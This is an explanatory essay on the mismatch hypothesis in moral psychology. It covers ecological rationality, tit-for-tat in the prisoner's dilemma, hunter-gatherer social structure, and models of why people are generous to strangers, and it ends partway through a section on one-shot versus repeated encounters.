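# Mismatch between moral heuristics and changed social environments

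## What does it mean for a moral rule to fit its social environment, or to stop fitting?

People settle many moral questions with rules of thumb, such as returning a favour, punishing a cheat or helping someone who has had bad luck. The mismatch hypothesis about morality holds that these rules work well in the kind of setting where they developed, usually a small group whose members know one another and meet repeatedly, but can go wrong in a different setting, such as a city of strangers, a national welfare system or a social media platform. The hypothesis draws on the view of psychologists who study decision making that a simple rule succeeds or fails only in relation to an environment. It also draws on evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by the problems that human ancestors faced, for the claim that the environment has changed faster than the rules. Van Vugt, De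 Vries and Li (2020), in *Nudging Evolutionary Mismatched Behaviors*, argue that mismatch explains many modern problems but concede that in many cases it is "still a working hypothesis".

### Simon's scissors

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses little information and does not try to compute the best option (following Gigerenzer 2010, *Moral Satisficing*). The alternative is to list every option, multiply the value of each possible consequence by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the one with the highest total. This works in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where the decision maker knows all the options, consequences and probabilities. People making decisions about a marriage or a neighbourhood do not know all of these.

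A heuristic can take less work than a complex method and still give a better answer. Gigerenzer's example comes from finance. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of computing the optimal mix of investments, but he split his own retirement savings equally among the alternatives. Later tests found that the equal split did better, because the optimal method relies on error-prone estimates from past prices. With fifty assets, it would need about 500 years of data to outperform the equal split. Equal division is therefore a good rule where data are scarce, but not necessarily in other environments.

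Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who founded this line of work, wrote in 1990 that rational behaviour is shaped by a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task environment and the mental capacities of the person acting. Studying only one of the two cannot explain the behaviour. Ecological rationality is the degree to which a heuristic succeeds because it fits the structure of the environment it is used in. A heuristic is "neither good nor bad per se" (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2020, *The Ecological Rationality of Situations*). Success also depends on the measure used, such as money, hours of care or lives saved, and a rule can do well by one measure and badly by another.

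### General rules with moral results

Gigerenzer uses organ donation to illustrate how the same rule can produce very different moral behaviour in different environments. When he wrote, about 28 per cent of Americans and 12 per cent of Germans had signed up as donors, while 99.9 per cent of the French and Austrians counted as potential donors. Selfishness cannot plausibly vary that much between Germany and Austria. Ignorance does not explain the gap either, since the Netherlands sent 12 million letters to a population of 16 million with practically no effect. The difference is that the law in France and Austria makes everyone a donor unless they opt out, while Germans have to opt in. Most people in both places seem to follow the same heuristic of leaving the default alone. The gap in registration overstates the effect on donation. An estimate that Gigerenzer cites puts actual donation rates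 only 25 to 30 per cent higher in the opt-out countries.

He proposes four such heuristics as a starting list:

- Follow the default: if there is one, do nothing about it.
- Imitate your peers: do what most of them do.
- Divide equally: split a resource into equal shares.
- Tit-for-tat: be kind at the first meeting, then copy whatever the partner did last.

Moral heuristics such as imitation can help a group coordinate, and can lead to conduct that people praise or condemn. Imitation, for example, spreads both charitable giving and discrimination.

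Equal division shows how a rule can defeat its own aim. Parents who split their time equally among their children every day will, over the years, give two children equal total time. With three, the middle child gets less, because the eldest has time alone with the parents before the others arrive and the youngest has time alone after the others leave. Todd and Gigerenzer report this pattern in data on 1,296 families in Syracuse, New York, where middle children received fewer hours of care and the shortfall grew with the gap between births. The result can be explained without assuming that parents had a favourite child, though other things surely influenced them as well.

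Gigerenzer avoids the phrase "moral heuristics" because it suggests that the mind uses one set of rules for moral decisions and another for the rest. He thinks the same rules serve both, while cultures change which matters count as moral and which as taste. Smoking near other people, for example, was once a private choice in Europe and is now an offence against them. At least one heuristic, the default rule of keeping the preset option, applies to both moral and other decisions. When Pennsylvania made the more expensive kind of car insurance the default, 79 per cent of drivers bought it; in New Jersey, where the cheaper kind was the default, 30 per cent bought the expensive one. Hardly anyone regards that choice as a question of conscience. This evidence doesn't rule out other heuristics that are specific to one kind of decision.

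### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

Of the four rules, tit-for-tat allows the most exact account of fit, because its success can be worked out on paper. The setting is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the player an amount c and gives the partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. A player's own payoff is then:

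| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

A player gets c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. If both players defect for this reason, both get 0, although each would have received b − c if both had cooperated. In a one-shot encounter, where the players will not meet again, a player who cares only about the payoff has no reason to cooperate.

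If the two meet repeatedly, with a probability w of another round after each one, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and each can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). Someone who always defects against a tit-for-tat player gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore yields more when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. If the helper loses 1 and the person helped gains 3, w must be greater than one in three. In a village where w is 0.9, steady cooperation brings an expected 20 and steady defection brings 3. Where w is only 0.2, cooperation brings 2.5, less than the defector's 3. At w = 0, the tit-for-tat player loses c by helping a partner who never has the chance to return the help.

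Direct reciprocity means helping someone because that same person may help in return. Mathematically, its success depends on the chance that the two will meet again, so the same rule can work in a village and fail among strangers.

Tit-for-tat has a weakness even in the village. If one player defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating defections. With the numbers above, each then averages 1 per round instead of 2. Gigerenzer compares this pattern to a vendetta in which each side can call its latest attack a fair response. His remedy is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. It forgives a single mistake, but a partner can exploit it by defecting every second round, averaging 2.5 while the forgiving player averages 0.5. Which version is better depends on whether mistakes or exploiters are more common in the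 social environment.

### Specialised rules from a smaller world

*Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2006) gives a different account, in a volume that Gigerenzer co-edited. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, use the term "moral heuristics", which Gigerenzer avoids, in its literal sense. They argue that natural selection equipped the mind with many separate moral heuristics, each for a different type of social situation. One governs the exchange of favours, and another the punishment of people who shirk shared work. A third governs the sharing of food, prompting generosity towards the unlucky and reluctance towards the idle. They compare the mind to an office computer, which needs separate programs for writing and calculation because no single design does both well.

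Each heuristic responds to a cue, a feature of a situation, such as a familiar face or a visible sign of need, that in the past reliably indicated what kind of situation it was. People feel the resulting intuition but aren't aware of the process that produced it. The chapter's best illustration is incest between brother and sister. How wrong people judge it to be varies with factors such as how long they lived in childhood with an older sibling of the opposite sex, which in ancestral conditions would have been a good sign of kinship. People are unaware of this influence, and they keep objecting to incest even after someone has answered every reason they can give. It is hard to see how imitation or following a default would produce this pattern.

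Cosmides and Tooby picture a past in which people lived in semi-nomadic bands of 25 to 100, many of them close relatives, though how far this picture holds is disputed. They write that moral rules shaped in such bands "cannot be expected to produce the same effects" elsewhere. In a nation of millions, the same cues still trigger the same intuitions, and voters and legislators then mistake a strong sense of what is right for knowledge of what will work.

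The two accounts have much in common. Cosmides and Tooby adopt the definition of a heuristic as a quick rule that uses limited information. Both accounts hold that no rule succeeds everywhere and explain bad results without appealing to bad character. They are also not completely incompatible, since Gigerenzer says his four heuristics are only examples and cites work by Cosmides and Tooby among the sources for others.

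Gigerenzer disagrees with Cosmides and Tooby about how specialised the rules are and where they came from. He regards most of them as general-purpose social rules, and Todd and Gigerenzer say the mind's toolbox is acquired "via evolution or learning". Cosmides and Tooby regard the rules as specialised and evolved. For Gigerenzer, a rule can fail to fit its environment even if the environment hasn't changed. In his example, the parents' rule fails when they have a third child, though families with three children are nothing new. For Cosmides and Tooby, a rule fails to fit because the present environment differs from the one in which it evolved. Here, "mismatch" refers only to their kind of failure, in which a heuristic shaped in one environment does worse in a changed one. "Moral heuristic" means only a heuristic that guides behaviour or judgement in matters people regard as right or wrong,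 which leaves open whether such rules form a separate part of the mind.

### How quickly a rule can adjust

A moral rule that people carry into a new setting may come from genetic evolution, their culture or their own experience, and its source affects how long a bad fit is likely to last.

Genetic change is slowest. Cosmides and Tooby estimate that a complex mental program takes thousands of years to evolve, so even farming is too recent to have produced new ones. Simpler traits can change faster. For example, some populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults after their ancestors began dairying.

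Culture changes faster than animal bodies do. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts, such as arrowheads, pots and houses, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. Over a thousand years, the typical artefact measurement changed by about 42 per cent and the typical animal measurement by about 6 per cent. Over a single year, the two were close, at 2.2 and 1.4 per cent. These figures can't be applied directly to moral rules, because they measure objects rather than norms. Perreault also points to forces that keep a culture stable, including conformity and the punishment of people who deviate, and these affect moral rules especially.

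Culture can therefore also produce mismatches. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) cite Robert Putnam's study of Italy as an example in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*. When Italy decentralised its government in the 1970s, northern provinces with a long history of trade guilds built efficient administrations. Southern provinces, which had inherited a hierarchy in which equals competed for the favour of superiors, did worse. The habits were about a thousand years old and the task was new, though Putnam did not describe this as mismatch. Van Vugt and colleagues give the example of people who bring a code of honour into a society where it does not fit.

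Individual learning can be the fastest way to adjust a rule, if the learner finds out that something has gone wrong. Parents who divide each day equally among their children get no such signal, because the shortfall builds up over eighteen years. So a rule's persistence in a new setting doesn't show that it is innate. Cosmides and Tooby think one experimental pattern is evidence against learning. In public goods games, players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. If nobody can punish the people who hold back, contributions fall round by round. When the same players start a new game, they start high again, at around 60 per cent of what they have. If they had learned that contributing does not pay, they should have started low. But a player who had learned from parents or playmates to be kind first and copy others afterwards would do the same, so the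 pattern fits an evolved rule and a learned one about equally well.

### Three ways to stop fitting

Mismatches differ in what has changed, and it helps to sort them into three kinds. The labels are not standard in the literature.

A false cue still triggers the heuristic but no longer indicates the situation it used to. For example, an elderly man gets a phone call from someone who knows his name, asks after his grandchildren and asks for a small loan. For most of his life, a caller like that was a friend, but this one bought the man's details from a list.

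When the payoff has changed, the person reads the situation correctly but the act now has different consequences. For example, a salesman helps a hospital's purchasing officer move house, and the officer later returns the favour by steering a contract to him. The officer does owe the salesman a favour, but the hospital pays for it, whereas a favour between neighbours would have been repaid with the officer's own money or time.

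A moral rule can stop fitting when the scale changes, because acts that are each harmless alone can add up to a bad result when many people do them. After a flood, a parcel of old clothes from the next village helps, but a hundred thousand parcels from across the country fill the depot that relief workers need for drinking water, even though no sender has misjudged the need.

Van Vugt and colleagues distinguish changes in the inputs that an evolved mechanism responds to from changes in the consequences of its outputs. These roughly correspond to false cue and changed payoff, respectively. Their distinction has no separate category for scale.

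It is not always clear whether a rule has failed because of a false cue or a changed payoff. Todd and Gigerenzer discuss the rule "trust your doctor", which serves patients well when the doctor is competent and wants only their health, but badly when the doctor earns a fee for each scan or fears a lawsuit. Of 824 American specialists at high risk of being sued, 93 per cent said that they practised defensive medicine, meaning that they chose tests and treatments to protect themselves. A patient who takes the white coat as a sign of disinterested advice is misled by a false cue. One who knows about the fees and defers anyway, out of habit, is facing a changed payoff. Telling patients about the fees might help the first patient but not the second, who already knows about them.

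### What a mismatch claim has to show

Lloyd and colleagues, a group of biologists and philosophers, say that a claim of mismatch must identify the trait, the environment in which it evolved, the new environment, and the harm that appears in the new one. A strong case also supplies the mechanism that connects the trait to the harm. These requirements matter because it is easy to make up a story in which some modern failing was once a virtue. For a moral heuristic, meeting them means naming the rule, describing the earlier setting and what the rule did there, saying what has changed, and showing that the change causes the harm.

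In a model case of mismatch, aquatic insects lay their eggs on solar panels, where the eggs die. Researchers proposed that the insects find water by its polarised reflection, and tested each step of this explanation. They measured the light coming off the panels and found that the panels polarised it more strongly than water does. In choice experiments, the insects preferred the panels. When the researchers altered the supposed cue by adding white borders that broke up the reflection, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

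Few claims about human morality come close to this standard. The old environment is gone, and the trait is harder to define, since "helping strangers" may be one rule or several. Critics often call such explanations just-so stories. Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is merely an untested hypothesis, and that all hypotheses start out untested. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives no reason to believe a particular story before it has been tested. Rival explanations must also be ruled out. Van Vugt and colleagues point out that fear or anger, however unpleasant, may be a working response to a real threat, in which case there is no mismatch.

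Novelty is not harmful in itself. The psychologist Stewart-Williams observes that people built the modern world partly to suit themselves, and that for much of the evolutionary past about half of all children died before age five.

Whether an outcome counts as a harm depends on whose standard is used. Lloyd and colleagues allow either evolutionary fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, or welfare more broadly. The choice can change whether a rule counts as having failed. A tit-for-tat player who is kind to a stranger met only once loses c, so the rule has failed by the standard of the player's own payoff. But the stranger gains b, which is larger than c, so the two together are better off than if the player had not helped.

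An argument can also go wrong by changing standards halfway. Cosmides and Tooby say explicitly that moral heuristics spread because they helped their bearers reproduce, and that selection did not design them for the general welfare, even in the bands where they evolved. They then judge the modern results by general welfare. Those results may well be bad, but showing that a rule has become worse at serving the general welfare requires showing how well it served the general welfare of the band, and its success in spreading genes does not show this.

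## How different were ancestral social environments from modern ones?

Supporters of the mismatch hypothesis usually assume that moral rules developed in small, stable bands that included many relatives. This assumption roughly fits the size of many foraging peoples' camps, but it fits their stability and kinship much less well. Some researchers also doubt that there was ever one typical way of life.

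### The standard picture

Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, call this account the nomadic-egalitarian model and trace it to Man the Hunter, a 1966 symposium that helped launch the study of hunter-gatherers. In the current version of the model, people lived in mobile bands of up to several dozen, within a language group of hundreds or a few thousand. They stored little, shared food as insurance against bad luck, and cooperated mostly with other members of their band. Gossip, teasing and sometimes violence kept ambitious people from dominating others. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, and Van Vugt and colleagues put the period since then at less than 1 per cent of human evolutionary time. On this view, the mind is therefore still largely adapted to life in bands.

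Most of the evidence on band size comes from foragers whom outsiders have observed in the last few centuries. Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, analysed data on 5,067 people in 32 such societies and found a mean band size of 28.2 adults. This mean counts each band once for each of its members, so it reflects the band size that the average person experiences. For example, if one band has 10 adults and another has 40, the average band has 25 adults, but the average adult lives in a band of 34.

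Bands also belong to larger communities. *Hunter–gatherer foraging networks promote information transmission* (2021), a modelling study, cites reports on 336 forager societies in which about ten families make up a band and three or four bands make up a community. At four or five people per family, a community has 120 to 200 members. OpenEvo's *Mismatch?*, a teaching page from a Max Planck institute, similarly describes people as adapted to groups of up to about 150 in close daily contact.

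### Who lives in a band

Most people who share a band are not genetic relatives, according to a 2011 analysis by Hill and colleagues. In *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021) compiled family trees for 15 camps of the Agta, who forage in the northern Philippines. They used the coefficient of relatedness, r, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. Agta adults had an average r of 0.074 with the other adults in their camp, and only about a quarter of adult pairs were genetic kin. The average is similar across 34 forager populations (0.080) but much higher among meerkats (0.34), which raise their young cooperatively.

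These numbers limit what kinship can explain. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives may carry it too. By Hamilton's rule, it spreads when r × b is greater than c, where r is relatedness, b is what the relative gains and c is what the helper loses. If the helper loses 1 and the relative gains 3, r has to exceed one third. With the same gain, r × b for a randomly chosen Agta campmate is only 0.22, so the gain would have to be more than 13 times the loss. Counting people's interest in the children of their in-laws roughly halves the required ratio, but it is still high. Kin selection alone would therefore not have favoured treating everyone in the camp as family.

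Unrelated campmates are not strangers, however. Almost every Agta adult has a kinship tie to somebody in the camp, and campmates who are unrelated to each other still share the work. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* (2024), a study of childcare among the Agta and the BaYaka, found that unrelated campmates and siblings were the two groups most involved with children. Among the Agta, reciprocity was the best predictor of who looked after an unrelated child. This is consistent with the mismatch hypothesis, under which direct reciprocity should work in this kind of setting.

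The camps were less stable than the standard picture implies. Dyble and colleagues scored how stable each camp's membership was between their visits, from 0 for complete turnover to 1 for no change, and the average was 0.51. A typical household could have lived in six or seven of the 15 camps through the husband's or wife's relatives. Someone who quarrelled with the neighbours could often move away, which must have weakened any threat of punishment within the camp.

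### How many people a forager meets

Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, measured contact between bands among the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania. They asked adults whether they had spoken with a randomly chosen adult of the same sex, shared meat with that person, or watched them make a tool. The study covered 1,201 pairs. Among the Ache, 87 per cent of pairs had spoken and 87 per cent had shared meat, over an average of 11 years. The Hadza figures, over seven years, were 40 and 26 per cent.

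The researchers estimated from the yearly rates that an Ache man would talk with 290 other men in his lifetime and a Hadza man with 427. A male chimpanzee interacts with about 21 other adult males. Including women and children, a forager's social world is about a thousand people, far more than the 150 that Robin Dunbar predicted from the size of the human brain.

Long lives account for much of the gap in social contact between these foragers and chimpanzees. Two Ache or Hadza who reach adulthood together can expect both to be alive for about 27 more years, compared with six for two male chimpanzees. If a pair has a 10 per cent chance of meeting each year, the chance that they meet at least once is 94 per cent over 27 years and 47 per cent over six. Ritual also increases contact. Ache adults have lifelong obligations to the people who cut their umbilical cord or washed them at birth, and in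 both societies ritual ties predicted contact better than kinship did.

Both peoples are small, have hostile neighbours and did not trade over long distances, so other foragers may have met more outsiders, though those who defended territories may have met fewer. The Ache answers also come from elderly people recalling life before 1971 about forty years later.

These studies suggest an ancestral social world much larger than a band of 25, but not an anonymous one. Direct reciprocity depends on people meeting again, which can still happen among a thousand acquaintances. The northern Ache numbered about 560 and the eastern Hadza about 950. In populations of that size, almost any two adults were likely to meet again, though perhaps not for years.

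Bird, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variability in the organization and size of hunter-gatherer groups*, go further and reject the idea that foragers live in small-scale societies. They observed the Martu of Australia's Western Desert, whose camps and foraging parties are often small. Most ties within these groups are between people who are not close biological relatives, and the groups draw their members from a large network that people maintain partly through shared ritual. On this evidence, camp size is a poor guide to the size of the society.

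### Large hunts and unequal villages

An average also hides variation in group size within a single people. Singh and Glowacki report that nine camps of the !Kung, in southern Africa, ranged from 9 to 117 residents in the same year. Mbuti archers in the Congo lived in camps of about 36 people, while the camps of Mbuti who hunted with nets averaged 150. The Arrernte of central Australia held a festival that lasted more than four months and drew people from all parts of a tribe of about 2,000.

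Such groups hunted and fought together, as well as gathering for ceremonies. *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (Boyd and Richerson, 2022) collects cases of foragers cooperating in the hundreds. In 1771, an explorer in the Canadian Arctic saw between 350 and 600 people using lines of stone cairns to drive caribou towards hunters. At a site in Colorado, people killed about 200 bison in a single event 8,500 years ago, and the quantity of meat suggests about 150 participants. In 19th-century Alaska, 350 to 400 Iñupiaq men raided a village of 600.

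Boyd and Richerson use this evidence against one version of the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that modern people cooperate in large groups because instincts that evolved in small groups misfire. They argue that if people cooperated on this scale for most of their history, natural selection had time to shape the instincts for it. They leave out settled and hierarchical foragers because many researchers reject these groups as models of the past.

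A defender of mismatch can answer that large hunts were too rare to affect natural selection much. Boyd and Richerson reply that in cold climates people needed the hides and fat from the autumn hunt to survive the winter, and that signs of communal hunting go back several hundred thousand years. This reply is weaker for Africa, where humans evolved, than for the Arctic, because communal hunts are more common above 30 degrees of latitude and nobody has observed large ones among the Hadza or the !Kung. Boyd and Richerson also looked for cases where they expected to find them, so their collection shows that mobile foragers could cooperate in the hundreds but not how often they did.

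Singh and Glowacki list low-mobility foragers in 34 regions of the world. Some lived in villages of more than 1,000 people, and some kept slaves. The Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly on fish and shellfish, had a hereditary ruler, tribute and full-time soldiers in the 1500s. Societies like these tend to develop where food is dense and reliable, especially on coasts and rivers.

Singh and Glowacki argue that people lived in such places throughout the Late Pleistocene, from about 129,000 to 11,500 years ago, and probably built similar societies there. Even a few rich places could have held a large share of the population. Suppose a region has 500 equal patches of land, and 499 hold foragers at !Kung densities. If the last patch is as crowded as the densest foraging settlements of New Guinea, about one in four of the region's people live on that patch.

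### From living foragers to the Pleistocene

The evidence for large or unequal societies in the Pleistocene is thin. Burials with lavish grave goods, such as those at Sungir in Russia, are mostly European and less than about 35,000 years old, and archaeologists dispute what they mean. Singh and Glowacki point to 27 African sites, between about 130,000 and 40,000 years old, where people exploited dense, reliable food, but they infer the kind of society from this evidence about diet. Much of the coast where better evidence might lie is now under water, because the sea has risen about 120 metres since the height of the last ice age.

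The standard picture relies on a similar inference from recent foragers, who may also be misleading models. Farmers and states took over many of the richest habitats, such as the Nile valley, so recent foragers are a biased sample. Contact also changed the remaining groups. By one estimate, the Mbuti got 60 per cent of their calories through exchange with farmers. The !Kung, the usual example of an equal society, may have had hereditary leaders before herders moved into their land in the 1920s.

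It seems safest to conclude that the human past included small mobile bands and probably other kinds of society, in unknown proportions. This affects which cues a mismatch theorist can propose. In experiments, people favour members of their own group even when researchers assign the groups by something as trivial as shirt colour. This habit would have been of little use to ancestors who dealt only with familiar bandmates, but it makes sense if they often had to cooperate with strangers from their own society. The experiments don't settle the matter, since people could also learn the habit by growing up among teams, schools and nations.

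### Can an old environment leave a fixed rule behind?

All of this assumes that the ancestral environment had a lasting effect on the mind. According to the plasticity objection, it need not have. If children learn norms from the people around them, each generation can acquire rules that suit its own surroundings, and the size of a Pleistocene band has no direct bearing on how people behave now.

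In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept part of this objection. They agree that human morality evolved amid competition between groups, which favoured loyalty to insiders and hostility to outsiders, but they think the hostility is conditional. They compare it to the armour that certain water fleas grow only when they detect chemicals from a predator. In people, the triggers would include competition for scarce resources and the threat of infectious disease. Where people feel safe and prosperous, a more inclusive morality can develop. Buchanan and Powell therefore reject the view that evolved limits on morality can change only as slowly as genes do.

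Critics object that this account still assumes a mismatch because it treats modern inclusive societies as a fragile exception to an ancient pattern. They point out that archaeologists lack evidence of widespread war between groups in the Pleistocene, and that cross-cultural research casts doubt on disease and competition as triggers. Some experiments have found no correlation between helping one's own group and hostility to others. An account based on a switch like the water flea's also omits people's ability to reflect on a situation and decide how to treat outsiders. The critics argue that minds develop within institutions, so it is misleading to contrast a fixed psychology with a changing society.

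These objections seriously weaken the claim that people are innately hostile to outsiders. They weaken the general idea of mismatch less, for two reasons.

Natural selection may fix how people learn, or which cues they respond to, even where the resulting behaviour varies. In the evidence on incest that Cosmides and Tooby cite, how strongly people object depends on their own childhood, but the cue, growing up alongside someone, seems to be the same for everyone. A plastic trait can still misfire when its cue is false. The water flea, for example, grows armour in response to a predator's chemical, so it would grow armour it did not need in a tank that contained the chemical but no predator.

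A mismatch can also arise within one lifetime. Van Vugt and colleagues describe how poor nutrition before birth can prepare a child for scarcity, which makes obesity more likely if food turns out to be abundant. Similarly, someone might learn in a village that people generally return favours, then move to a city where many do not. This kind of mismatch can be explained without a theory about the Pleistocene. People who grew up in the city should share the villager's misplaced trust to some extent if it comes from an evolved response to friendly faces, but not if it comes from experience.

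### What has changed, whichever past is right

Popular accounts seem to overstate the contrast with modern life when they claim that ancestral people never dealt with strangers and were all equal. Boyd and Richerson describe foragers in northern California who distrusted outsiders but had rules for receiving them. A trader could approach another tribe's village, announce himself and ask for his trade partner. Among the Hadza, 28 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women could not name a fellow Hadza from a photograph. Differences of rank are not new, though the size of modern fortunes may well be. Recent foragers have ranged from near equality to slavery, and nobody has shown that the Pleistocene range was much narrower.

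Other contrasts, such as anonymity, are safer to draw because they depend on cities, writing and telecommunications, which no Pleistocene society had. The Californian trader had a partner in the village who could identify him, and anyone who robbed him might have to pay compensation. A person who writes an insult from an anonymous account has no such ties to the target and, as OpenEvo notes, does not have to look the target in the eye the next day.

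The number of contacts has also grown well beyond anything recorded among foragers. The social world of an Ache or Hadza adult consisted of about a thousand people over a lifetime, while a single online post can reach more than that in an hour. Online posts also travel faster than news did among the northern Ache, who usually camped 10 to 30 kilometres from the next band. News of a quarrel spread at walking pace, so tempers had some time to cool before distant people heard about it.

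Records now last longer too. Among the Yurok, Hupa and Karok of California, an offender and a victim negotiated a payment, and once the offender had paid, a victim who showed a grudge committed a new offence. Stories about the quarrel could survive for years, but they faded and changed as people retold them. An online post can stay exactly as its author wrote it, and people can read it without knowing about any later apology or settlement.

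Some of these changes are much older than others. People have lived in cities and kept written records for thousands of years, which is long enough for cultures to develop ways of dealing with strangers and debts. Instant messages to a worldwide audience are only a few decades old, so customs for handling them have had far less time to form.

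## Why are people generous to strangers they will never meet again?

People give up their seats on buses, help parents carry prams down stairs and donate to charities whose beneficiaries they will never meet. *Why humans might help strangers* lists such acts, and *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* adds the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country he does not plan to visit again. The law does not require the tip, the waiter is not a relative, and nobody the traveller knows is watching. The usual form of direct reciprocity, in which the recipient later returns the favour, cannot explain the tip because the two will not meet again.

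Everyday kindness can always bring some hidden return, so researchers test generosity with games played for money. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, describe the usual precautions. Players never learn who their partners are, and in some experiments even the researchers cannot see what any individual chose. The stakes have occasionally approached three months' income.

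About half of players cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, according to *Humans expect generosity*. The pattern is clearest when the players move in turn. Suppose both players get 5 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and the partner gets nothing. A second player who has seen the first one cooperate can get 7 by defecting or 5 by cooperating, and the game then ends. In versions where players can give intermediate amounts, 40 to 60 per cent of second players give more when they have received more. A similar share give nothing, regardless of what the first player does.

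### Misplaced reciprocity or real concern

According to the mismatch account, players who are generous to strangers are applying a rule that evolved for lasting relationships. Our ancestors usually met new acquaintances again, so the mind treats a stranger as a possible long-term partner, even in a laboratory where no second meeting can happen.

On the rival account, people have evolved a real concern for others or for the norms of their group. Fehr and Henrich call people's willingness to reward kindness and punish unfairness, even when this leaves them worse off and they can expect nothing in return, strong reciprocity. Many supporters of this view explain it by competition between groups. Selfish people do better than cooperative people within a group, but groups with many cooperators beat groups with few. If competition between groups has a strong enough effect, cooperation spreads through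 genes or cultural norms. The trait would then have evolved to produce generosity to strangers, so that generosity would not have to be explained as a mistake.

### The cost of a wrong guess

For years, the mismatch account was only a verbal argument. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) turned it into a model in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*. They start from the premise that people deciding whether to help can't be certain an encounter is one-shot, because the two might meet again as long as both are alive. A person can therefore err either by cooperating in an encounter that turns out to be the only one, or by defecting at the start of what would have been a long relationship.

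The costs of these mistakes are very unequal. Take the earlier example, in which helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3. If a relationship lasts ten rounds when it lasts at all, and the partner plays tit-for-tat, the player's total payoffs are:

| | Ten-round relationship | One-shot encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 20 | 2 |
| Player defects | 3 | 3 |
| Gain from cooperating | 17 | −1 |

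If p is the chance that the relationship will continue, cooperating is the better choice when 17p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p exceeds 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of never seeing the stranger again should still cooperate.

More generally, if each round leads to another with probability w, and the partner is sure to play tit-for-tat, cooperation pays when

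p > c(1 − w) / [(b − c)w].

The threshold falls as relationships get longer or help becomes more valuable. It rises if the partner may be a defector. In the example, p has to exceed 1 in 9 if only half of potential partners would reciprocate.

Delton and colleagues then tested whether natural selection would lead to this answer. They simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations, pairing them at random for either a one-shot game or a repeated one. Each agent received a number as a cue, representing everything a person might notice about a stranger, such as a familiar accent or the distance from home. Higher numbers were more common in repeated games, but the ranges overlapped, so the cue was never fully reliable. Agents that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their settings with occasional small mutations.

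In one set of simulations, the agents calculated the odds perfectly and then believed the game was one-shot or repeated, whichever was likelier. How often they cooperated when they believed it was one-shot could evolve, starting near zero, the supposedly rational value. With half of all games one-shot, a benefit of 3 and a moderately informative cue, agents who believed a game was one-shot were wrong 16 per cent of the time. They still evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the games they believed were one-shot when repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96 per cent when they averaged ten. With a better cue, they were wrong only 7 per cent of the time, and in the ten-round condition they cooperated in 47 per cent of these games. The simple formula gives a threshold of 12.5 per cent for five rounds and 5.6 per cent for ten. Cooperation was weakest where the chance of error was only just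 above the threshold, as one would expect.

In another set of simulations, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but they could evolve to need more or less evidence before believing that a game was repeated. They became very reluctant to conclude that a game was one-shot. In a typical case, they cooperated in about 60 per cent of games that really were one-shot and defected in only 1 per cent of those that were repeated.

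The result held when the researchers made agents defect by accident one time in twenty and replaced tit-for-tat with a strategy that never forgives. One-shot cooperation failed to evolve mainly where relationships were so short, or help was worth so little, that reciprocity itself brought no net benefit.

### When the odds change

In these simulations, generosity to strangers is a good rule on average. It becomes a mismatch only when the chance of meeting again falls and the rule stays the same. If that chance is 1 per cent, the player in the worked example gains 17 one time in a hundred and loses 1 the other 99 times, an average loss of about 0.82 per encounter. A tourist or a commuter in a large city may face such odds many times a day.

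How the rule goes wrong depends on whether generosity evolved through people's judgments about future encounters or through their desire to help. If people need overwhelming evidence before they regard an encounter as one-shot, a stranger's friendliness is a false cue, because it suggests a future meeting that won't happen. If they recognise that an encounter is one-shot but still want to help, the case is closer to a changed payoff.

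Either way, the rule has to be fairly crude. The agents in the first set of simulations calculated the odds exactly but acted only on a yes-or-no belief, so they treated a 40 per cent chance of meeting again the same as a 1 per cent chance. An agent that compared the odds directly with 1 in 18 would help in a village and stop helping in an airport. The model shows why selection would favour generosity under uncertainty, but it is an additional assumption that this generosity persists where the uncertainty has almost gone.

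Delton and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent rate of one-shot encounters is probably ten times too high for ancestral bands. The figures for the Ache and Hadza give this some support, since almost any two adults within either people were likely to meet again. Encounters with outsiders are harder to judge. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2013), in *Meeting now suggests we will meet again*, add that meeting someone is itself evidence that you will meet them again. This is plausible for people who live near each other, because people most often meet those who use the same waterhole or trail.

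### Do people know the difference?

Before the model existed, Fehr and Henrich argued that people can tell one-shot encounters from repeated ones. They cite experiments in which players either met a new partner in each of ten rounds or kept the same one. Players who moved second cooperated much more when they kept the same partner. In a public goods game where players could punish each other, contributions reached 95 per cent of players' endowments when groups stayed together and 60 to 70 per cent when they did not.

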